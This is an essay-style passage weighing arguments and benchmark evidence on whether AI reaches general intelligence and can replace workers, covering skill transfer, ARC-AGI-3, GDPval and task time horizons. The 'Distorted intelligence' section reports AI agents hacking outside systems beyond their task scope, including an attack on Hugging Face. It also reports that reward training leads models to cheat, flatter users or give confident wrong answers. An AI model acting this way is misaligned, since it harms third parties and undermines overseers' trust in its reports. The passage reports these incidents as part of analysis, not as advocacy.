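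Landgrebe and Smith's discussion of test results is more persuasive than their impossibility argument. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's problems in February 2026 and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that their training data included those solutions. When researchers released SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that draws partly on private code, leading models scored roughly 23 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of that gap reflects the harder problems, and that bad tests cannot prove AGI impossible.

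They predict that machines will fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long instruction is a new sequence, and language models carry out many of them. A weaker prediction, that performance falls as situations become less familiar, is much more plausible. But this is a testable claim about degree, and it gives no reason to think the fall will always be as large as it is now.

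### From performance to ability

Even a machine that does a task perfectly may lack the ability that a person would use to do it. *Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020) gives several everyday examples. Someone making toast over a fire has to watch the bread, recognise when it is done and adjust its distance from the heat. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance for the right time. Someone carving a rabbit out of chocolate needs to know what rabbits look like and how to move a knife, whereas with a mould that knowledge is built into the shape. Both tools replace human thought, but neither would normally be called artificial intelligence.

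Grace explains this by comparing costs. People can apply their intelligence to almost anything, so they use it first when a problem is new. If the problem keeps coming up, it may be worth paying for an inflexible tool that does exactly what they need. For example, if a mould costs $500 and saves $5 of carving per chocolate rabbit, it pays for itself after 100 rabbits. But a confectioner who wants a single chocolate portrait of her daughter will still hire a carver.

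This is a decisive objection to treating automation as proof of intelligence. Dreyfus had made a similar point about a program that simulated investment banking procedures. He argued that people had needed intelligence to find the rules, but a program that followed them shed no light on that intelligence. But Grace's examples are mixed evidence for the unemployability thesis. They support Susskind's view that machines can take over cognitive work without thinking as people do. They also suggest that narrow tools will leave rare and unpredictable tasks to people, because nobody would recover the cost of building a tool for each one. A flexible machine could take over those tasks too, because it wouldn't need a separate tool for each.

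*The Great AI Paradox* (2017), an essay by Brian Bergstein in MIT Technology Review, distinguishes between learning machines behaving intelligently and being intelligent. He writes that a computer that wins at Go has no idea that it is playing Go and not golf. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could book a restaurant table in 2017, but it would also try to book a table at the Mayo Clinic, a hospital, if someone asked.

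Bergstein takes another example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who asks how a crocodile would do in a steeplechase. People know that crocodiles cannot jump hedges, so they answer "badly". A computer could search all the world's text, find no mention of a crocodile in a steeplechase and conclude that a crocodile could not compete. It would be roughly right for a bad reason, and the same method would give absurd answers to other questions. Language models now answer questions like this easily, but Levesque's example has been on the web for years, so a correct answer to that one proves little.

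Defenders of the beyond-human thesis can reply that only results matter. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well it performs and leaves open how it works inside. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that some researchers likewise define AGI by what a system can accomplish, partly because outcomes are easier to measure than inner processes. If a machine cured cancer, patients would recover and cancer researchers could lose their jobs whether or not the machine understood what cancer was.

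I think this reply answers the demand that machines be conscious or think as people do. But nobody can observe all of a machine's results in advance. We can't tell from a thousand good restaurant bookings what Alexa will do when the place is a hospital, but we can if we know that it matches names to a booking system. How a machine works is therefore evidence of what it will do in other situations, even for people who care only about results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that a definition of AGI should not settle whether human-like results require human-like processes, because that is an empirical question.

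### Distorted intelligence

The economist Daron Acemoglu accepts that current systems have impressive abilities, but doubts that these amount to general intelligence. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he responds to several incidents in which AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents noted in their logged reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Acemoglu compares AI to a car with a powerful engine but steering and brakes that don't work, rather than to a supercar with a mind of its own, which he says is the usual interpretation.

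Acemoglu's explanation begins with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for scoring well on a measure such as users' approval or the number of tasks completed. These measures are imperfect, so a model may learn to cheat, flatter users or give wrong answers confidently. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) quotes an earlier version of this argument, which he posted on X in September.

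He also suspects that training a model for one task damages its performance on others. Developers train the same model for coding, legal work and advanced mathematics, and each round of training adjusts the whole model, so it may gain a new skill while becoming unpredictably less reliable. If so, he writes, the result is "a brittle house of cards" rather than a model advancing quickly towards superintelligence. He admits that models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. He proposes using AI in separate applications with narrow tasks, such as a system that does only legal work.

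In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu adds that autonomous, goal-driven behaviour is not the same as intelligence, since plants and insects also behave this way. He describes intelligence as general-purpose, holistic and usually well adapted to its environment. The economist Joshua Gans replies that AI could be "super AND distorted". A machine might be extremely capable and still pursue the wrong objective, as in Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips.

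Gans is right that bad objectives don't imply weak abilities. The attack on Hugging Face seems to support his reading, since a merely brittle system would probably have failed at its task without breaking into another company's computers. But this answers only the part of Acemoglu's argument about objectives. If training a model in law made it worse at medicine, adding skills would not lead to general capability, and Gans does not address that possibility. The disagreement depends on whether training in one area usually helps or harms performance in others, which researchers can measure.

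Gans also objects to Acemoglu's remedy. He argues that keeping AI within approved domains would prevent the experiments through which people discover new uses for it, and that people have learned to live with one another's distortions. Acemoglu's proposal also weakens any reassurance about jobs that people might take from the conflation objection. If separate systems for law, coding and accounting worked as well as he hopes, they could displace many lawyers, programmers and accountants without any general intelligence.

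### From human level to beyond it

Dubhashi and Lappin dispute the inference that AI must surpass people because computers improve exponentially. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil based this inference on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dubhashi and Lappin reply that Moore's Law describes hardware, which will eventually reach physical limits, and that AI itself has advanced in irregular spurts. A faster chip may produce answers sooner without making them more accurate.

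They also argued in 2017 that nearly all recent advances involved narrow tasks, such as recognising images, for which people had labelled large amounts of data. They wrote that superintelligence was logically possible, as were many other threats, but considered its probability "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future. Bergstein similarly compares its probability to that of an asteroid destroying civilisation. Since nobody knows of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, he thinks people have more pressing problems.

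The objection to Moore's Law succeeds against Kurzweil's argument, but later developments have weakened the rest. Language models learn mostly from ordinary, unlabelled text, and they perform many tasks that require reasoning. The feedback argument depends on whether AI can speed up AI research, so it doesn't need Moore's Law to continue. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) dismisses the feedback argument as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He may be right that new ideas are needed, but the argument's age is no evidence against it. Its supporters expect automated researchers to find the missing ideas, so critics need to show why those researchers couldn't.

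Mitchell objects on different grounds, arguing that human intelligence is a closely integrated system in which emotions, desires, common sense and a sense of self may be inseparable. Bostrom's paperclip machine would have superhuman planning ability but lack the common sense that might stop it, and she finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support such a combination. Her argument is a reason not to assume that machines can have human abilities without human limitations. But the evidence comes from people, whose abilities evolved together in one kind of brain, so it can't show that every possible intelligence must have the same parts.

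### From capability to unemployment

Bergstein's essay opens with two familiar ideas: that computers could soon automate more jobs than society is prepared for, and that their skills will "stack up" until machines are far smarter than people. He thinks the first is already happening but need not lead to the second. This is the simplest form of the conflation objection, and it is correct, because narrow machines could do a great deal of paid work.

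The same separation weakens the objection when critics use it against the unemployability thesis. Dubhashi and Lappin call the jump to superintelligence "more than fanciful", but they consider job loss a real and substantial threat that already extends to accountants and to medical and legal consultants. They cite reports that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades. Bergstein, by contrast, expects human labour to remain necessary for a very long time because machines lack common sense. So critics who agree about superintelligence can disagree about work, and capability alone can't settle the matter because employers also care about cost.

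Bergstein also calls the worry about superintelligence a diversion from existing problems, such as inequality and biased software. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* objects to similar reasoning in an earlier article by Acemoglu, because present dangers are no evidence against future ones. The objection is logically correct. A government with limited time may have good reason to help unemployed accountants first, but that choice would not be evidence of how capable machines will become.

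## Does skill at one task carry over to others?

If training a model for one kind of work makes it worse at others, as Acemoglu suspects, adding skills will not lead to general capability. If skills carry over, a model that has learned to draft contracts should learn medicine more easily, and it might manage an occupation it was never trained for. Researchers have looked for carry-over in scores on existing tests and in how models handle unfamiliar problems.

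### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. Psychologists measure how strong the pattern is by extracting a general factor, the single dimension that best summarises the scores.

They start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each test. They express each score as a distance above or below the test's average, rescaled so that every test has the same spread. They then look for the weighted sum of the tests that separates people most widely. This sum, known as the first principal component, serves as the general factor, and its strength is the share of all the variation in scores that it accounts for. If n tests all correlate with one another at the same level, r, then

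share = [1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

A single factor would account for 20 per cent of the variation in scores on five unrelated tests, and 60 per cent if every pair of tests correlated at 0.5. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in cognitive test scores.

A strong general factor in test scores need not come from a single ability. History and chemistry exams both depend on memory, careful reading and a willingness to revise, so students who did well in one would tend to do well in the other even if general intelligence did not exist. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes the factor, which summarizes correlations between scores, from the claim that a single underlying capacity causes those correlations.

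Language models have a general factor too. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models on 12 tests in 2024 and found a factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They called it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. Similarly, a student who has revised every subject thoroughly will get high marks in all of them, but those marks are weak evidence of how she would do in a subject she has never studied.

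Krakauer's own data cover 14 tests and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. Nineteen of the models have scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those models' scores on the five tests. He then left out the science test and looked at each period of AI development separately.

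| Period | Number of models | Share of variation from the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as laboratories that had all been training larger models on more data began to pursue different methods, such as training models to reason at length before answering. But the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could have changed it a great deal. He acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a second factor. When he added models to a pool one by one, the general factor never fell below 90 per cent.

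The tests may also explain some of the decline. Two professional mathematicians might score 98 and 97 on a primary school arithmetic test, and the difference would reflect a careless mistake. As the best models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them become similarly uninformative and stop correlating with their scores on other tests. Krakauer discusses this saturation as a problem for tracking models over time. It could also weaken the factor even if the models had not specialised.

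### Why scores can rise together without carry-over

Suppose a school tests the reading and swimming of children aged five to fifteen. The scores will correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even though reading doesn't help anyone swim. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything. To allow for this, Krakauer compared each model's scores with those expected from its release date. The factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. Improvement over time therefore accounts for only part of the pattern.

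Other common causes could produce the rest. If every laboratory divided its budget equally between training in law, medicine and programming, and training in each subject didn't help with the other two, richer laboratories would still have better models in all three. A general factor could then account for all of the variation even though no skill had carried over. In reality, language models also learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers know which tests others will use to judge them.

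Krakauer also reports negative correlations that appear to support Acemoglu, but they are mostly a consequence of his method. After he removed the general factor from the five core tests, seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one area come at the expense of another. If a student scores 70 in history, 60 in French and 50 in physics, subtracting her average leaves +10, 0 and −10. These remainders always add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative, even if studying history did her physics no harm. When five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, as Krakauer's do, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

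The pairs of tasks that remain positively correlated are more informative. Performance in competition mathematics still correlates with performance in graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that models have clusters of related skills as well as a general tendency to do well or badly across tasks.

To test carry-over directly, researchers could train one copy of a model in law, leave a second copy alone, and give both a medical exam. If the copy with legal training did better, skill would have carried over. If it did worse, the result would support Acemoglu's view. Comparing finished products can't replace this experiment, because they also differ in size, data and training methods.

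The same limitation applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models not trained to reason improved by only 6 points a year. This difference would be expected if learning to reason helped with many kinds of problem, or if laboratories had started to spend much more on every kind of problem separately. A single scale is a fair summary only when scores rise together, so the index depends on the general factor and can't explain it.

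### Ten abilities and how to average them

Tests of professional knowledge tend to measure what language models are good at. The models score much less evenly on the ten-ability test from Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes abilities that most adults take for granted. Each ability counts for up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
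| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 improved in seven of the ten abilities, so progress was broad. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A junior lawyer with this profile would know more case law than her colleagues, but each week she would forget her clients' names and what the partners had taught her the week before.

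These figures may now be badly out of date. On 19 August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 2026 models may have a different profile, and their official total scores would be a better guide to general capability than another mathematics exam.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the ten scores. In an ordinary average, a strength makes up for a weakness, so a system that scores 100 and 0 on two abilities looks as capable as one that scores 50 on both. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. He therefore combines the scores with the same averaging formula that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links. Its exponent, p, controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric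 mean, which is 50 for the balanced system and 0 for the unbalanced one. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak areas even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

The 24 per cent is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how Fourati treats scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with 0.0001 per cent, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent would give about 39 per cent. Nobody could tell from GPT-5's behaviour which of these figures is right.

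Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average still seems correct, but it affects only how to describe a system that falls short of AGI, because every average is 100 when all ten scores are 100. No formula can settle how much a weakness matters in practice. The forgetful lawyer might do quite well if she kept a thorough notebook, but the notebook would be useless if she could not read.

### Learning a game without instructions

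Unlike these tests, ARC-AGI-3 is designed mainly to measure how quickly a system learns something new. It is a collection of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or even the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would help little.

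The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the scoring rewards quick learning. A system's score on a level it completes is

level score = (actions a person needs / actions the system needs)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent, so a system that tries everything until something works scores almost nothing. Using fewer actions than the person adds a small bonus, and later levels count for more. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. It made these harder than the 25 public games and different from them, so that developers can't prepare a system for them by studying the public ones.

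The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. It invited ten members of the public to try each game and kept the game if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person might fail at many of the games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent on the revised figures. Two months later the foundation examined 160 recorded attempts by two newer models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. One was that the models often identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out how to rotate a container and pour paint from it, but never combined these actions to copy the target picture. Another was that the models treated new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout,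 and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

The remaining failure is the most relevant to carry-over. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game using a false rule, that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. It then applied the same rule to the second level, which required the real one, and never recovered. A high score on a familiar task could hide the same kind of misunderstanding.

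The failures of these early 2026 models may be partly due to the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, rather than to an inability to learn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and discarded the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model could still see brief notes it had written, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

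OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and the foundation does not accept results on the public games as a measure of progress. But the change gave the model no information about the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and her score would be a poor measure of how well she could learn. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, so GPT-5.6 Sol with a working memory was not far behind.

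### GPT-6 Astra

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the foundation's semi-private games, depending on the harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum reasoning effort with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and preserves only the notes a model writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI built for its own models. These keep the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grows too long. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

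The Standard harness allows fair comparisons between models, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter gives a better idea of what a customer would get, since OpenAI's products keep these features switched on. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement for two months.

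Astra also learned efficiently. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned next. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can handle only situations covered by their training data.

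OpenAI might have trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, which would make the result less impressive. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours by name, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not say which colour each one stood for. A model can't memorise solutions to the private ARC-AGI-3 games, but it can still practise on similar games. Even so, a model that learned to work out unfamiliar games by playing others would have a skill that carries over at least from one game to another.

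The score of 99.9 per cent also encouraged claims that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games have fixed rules and clear endings, which much of life lacks. For example, a lawyer negotiating a divorce can't start the negotiation over, and her client may change his mind about what he wants.

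Astra's result also doesn't settle whether it is AGI under the other cognitive and economic definitions, because the games don't test long-term memory storage and solving coloured puzzles isn't paid work. People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may therefore agree about everything it can do.

Cost also affects whether people will keep their jobs. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $18 for each game they finished. Astra had matched the testers at learning but was still nineteen times as expensive, though prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall.

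### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that laboratories would not train skills into models one by one if the models learned as people do. A junior lawyer learns a new filing system by using it for a week, without first practising thousands of times on a replica. If laboratories pay for such practice, they presumably don't expect their models to learn the skill on the job.

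*ARC-AGI-3* supports Patel's premise. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and a computer can check their answers exactly. Assembling the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so companies do it first where they expect a profit. The paper concludes that language models still depend on task-specific training, whereas human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a field. This overstates the difference, since even a brilliant lawyer will reason badly about a chess position if she has never studied chess. But she can start learning chess on her own, while a model needs a company to pay for its training.

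One reply is that training in advance may be cheaper than learning at work. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model in advance to use the filing system, and $50 in mistakes and supervision for each copy that learns it at work. With 100,000 copies, learning at work would cost $5 million, so a company might choose to train in advance even if the model could learn as well as any person. This reply fails if developers can transfer what one copy has learned to all the others, because only one copy would then need to learn the system, at a cost of $50.

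A better reply to Patel is that customers want a product that works on the first day. Medical students can learn from patients, but they practise on mannequins because beginners' mistakes are dangerous. A law firm might likewise refuse a model that had to lose cases before it became competent. Training in one skill can also teach a more general one. For example, practice in mathematics might teach models to check their own reasoning. Patel's argument is therefore good evidence that laboratories don't yet rely on models learning on the job, but weaker evidence that the models can't do it.

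Astra's performance is the best evidence that they can, at least for a short time. It learned each game while playing and carried what it learned from one level to the next. But most of these games take a person only a few minutes, while a lawyer builds her judgement over years. She also keeps what she has learned when she moves to the next client. Researchers call this continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills from experience without losing old ones.

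Written notes can partly serve this purpose. A model could keep a file on each partner's preferences and read it every morning, just as Astra kept notes on the rules of a game. Notes are less useful for skills that people can't put into words, such as sensing that a client is about to accept a lower offer. A developer could instead retrain the model on its recent work, which might turn experience into lasting skill but might also damage existing skills, as Acemoglu worries. The firm's clients might also object if a model trained on their secrets were later used by a competitor.

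Whether skill carries over affects how long people would keep new kinds of work, because training a model for a single occupation, like Grace's chocolate mould, has to pay for itself. Suppose a laboratory must spend $2 million to train a model for each new occupation, and earns $10,000 a year for every worker the model replaces. If the occupation employed 50 people, the laboratory would need four years to recover the money and might not bother. If it employed 5,000, the laboratory would need about two weeks. Laboratories would therefore automate any new occupation that grew to employ many people, and a model that could learn on the job would put the small ones at risk too.

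## Does automating the tasks amount to automating the job?

A model trained for an occupation may be able to do most of the tasks but still be unable to do the job. The job also requires deciding which task comes next, noticing when one has gone wrong and making the results fit together. To see how much this matters, researchers have tested AI on work that customers have paid for and on tasks that experienced professionals consider typical of their jobs.

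### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible customer from a spreadsheet of prices. An expert compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

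The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50 per cent is slightly below parity. If 14 per cent of comparisons were ties and the two sides won equally often, the model would score 57 per cent.

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. By February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9 per cent for that model. For GPT-5.6's launch in July, OpenAI used a different version of the test, which compares models with one another rather than with people. On the usual Elo scale, the results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5, which had been compared with experts, about four times out of five. That is a large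 improvement, but it doesn't show how often Sol would beat a professional.

The Remote Labor Index, the test of 240 freelance projects, has a different design. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers, including the client's brief, the client's files and the freelancer's work. An AI system gets the same brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

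Manus succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in the first round, but those projects were worth only $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2 per cent. Nearly half of the AI systems' deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and about a sixth had corrupt or unusable files. One system produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other deliverables, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

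Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The last figure slightly revises the 16.1 per cent in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the work | Tasks professionals wrote for the test | Projects freelancers had already completed |
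| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio, web apps |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in the first round | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No published comparison with experts | 15.8% |

Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newest ones had up to 24 hours and more than thirty professional applications. But better conditions can't explain most of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent after the testers extended the time limit and added software, and Fable 5 did much better than the two other models the Center for AI Safety tested alongside it.

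An AI that can complete a project acceptably may still cost more than a person. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, because it fails more than five projects for every one it passes. Freelancers charged an average of $633 per project. The real cost per success was probably lower than $950, since most projects finished within the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

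### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matches or beats the expert in 85 per cent of GDPval comparisons but satisfies the client in 6 per cent of freelance projects. Both tests compare the model's output with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so most of this gap must come from differences in the work.

Brand and Burnham suggested that the freelance projects are harder partly because they take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models did no worse on the long ones, and if anything slightly better. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some programming that would take a person hours.

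A better explanation is that the two benchmarks require different kinds of output. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models learned from enormous amounts of text. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards multimedia projects because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block.

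Neither score therefore represents all remote work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, so 15.8 per cent is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Similarly, 85 per cent is not the share of office work that GPT-5.5 can do. The freelance scores may also be out of date, because Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.9 per cent on a computer-aided design test on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3, so the weakness in visual work may be shrinking.

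Both tests also give the model everything it needs and little else, whereas a lawyer has to find the right lease among thousands of files about other clients. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, that includes some of this clutter. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the folders contain duplicates and half-finished work on unrelated projects. The tasks take experts only about two hours, but the best model in February 2026 scored 30 per cent, when the top GDPval score was 74 per cent. The clutter may explain part of the gap, but the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so it is difficult to tell how much.

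In all of these tests, the model receives one set of instructions and delivers one set of results. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval doesn't capture work that requires building up context or improving a draft in response to comments. If a client tells a freelancer halfway through a job that he wanted a house, not a flat, the freelancer has to start again, charge him more or talk him out of it. None of the tests measures whether a model could do the same.

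Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on the tests would not mean that AI had automated whole occupations. They expect people to spend less time doing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers have already begun to do. This seems right for the current tests, but the fact that they leave some work out isn't evidence that AI can't do that work.

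### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time skilled people need, not the time the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or run overnight and fail.

METR first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

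p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

When t equals h, the bracket equals 2 and the chance of success is one half, whatever k is. If k is 1, the model reaches 80 per cent reliability only on tasks no longer than a quarter of h, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Real models have been close to this. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour and an 80 per cent horizon of about fifteen minutes.

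The gap widens at higher standards. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and k is 1.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 minutes |

The first row may be enough for an employer who can easily recognise a bad result and try again, but a hospital calculating drug doses would need a much stricter standard than the last row. The 99 per cent figure is the least certain of the four because METR's tasks contain mistakes and ambiguities, so even a perfect model would fail some of them.

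In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. If only five tasks took a person 16 hours, a model with a true horizon of 16 hours should complete two or three of them, and a model with twice that horizon should complete three or four. One lucky success could make the two models indistinguishable. The shorter tasks don't help much in telling them apart, because both models complete nearly all of them.

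The figure therefore shows that Mythos Preview can do some software projects that take a skilled person two days. It can't show how much longer a project the model could complete, and it is weak evidence about other kinds of work. The time-horizon method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which was not true of the freelance projects. An estimate based on software would have predicted a model's performance at bathroom design very poorly.

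### Errors, checking and repair

Most jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a job has ten successive steps, and a machine does each correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the machine gets the whole job right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10).

A machine can therefore do well at single tasks and still usually fail at the whole job. But by the same arithmetic, a modest improvement on each step can greatly improve success on the whole. If a machine's success rate on each step of a ten-step job rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the job rises from 35 to 60 per cent.

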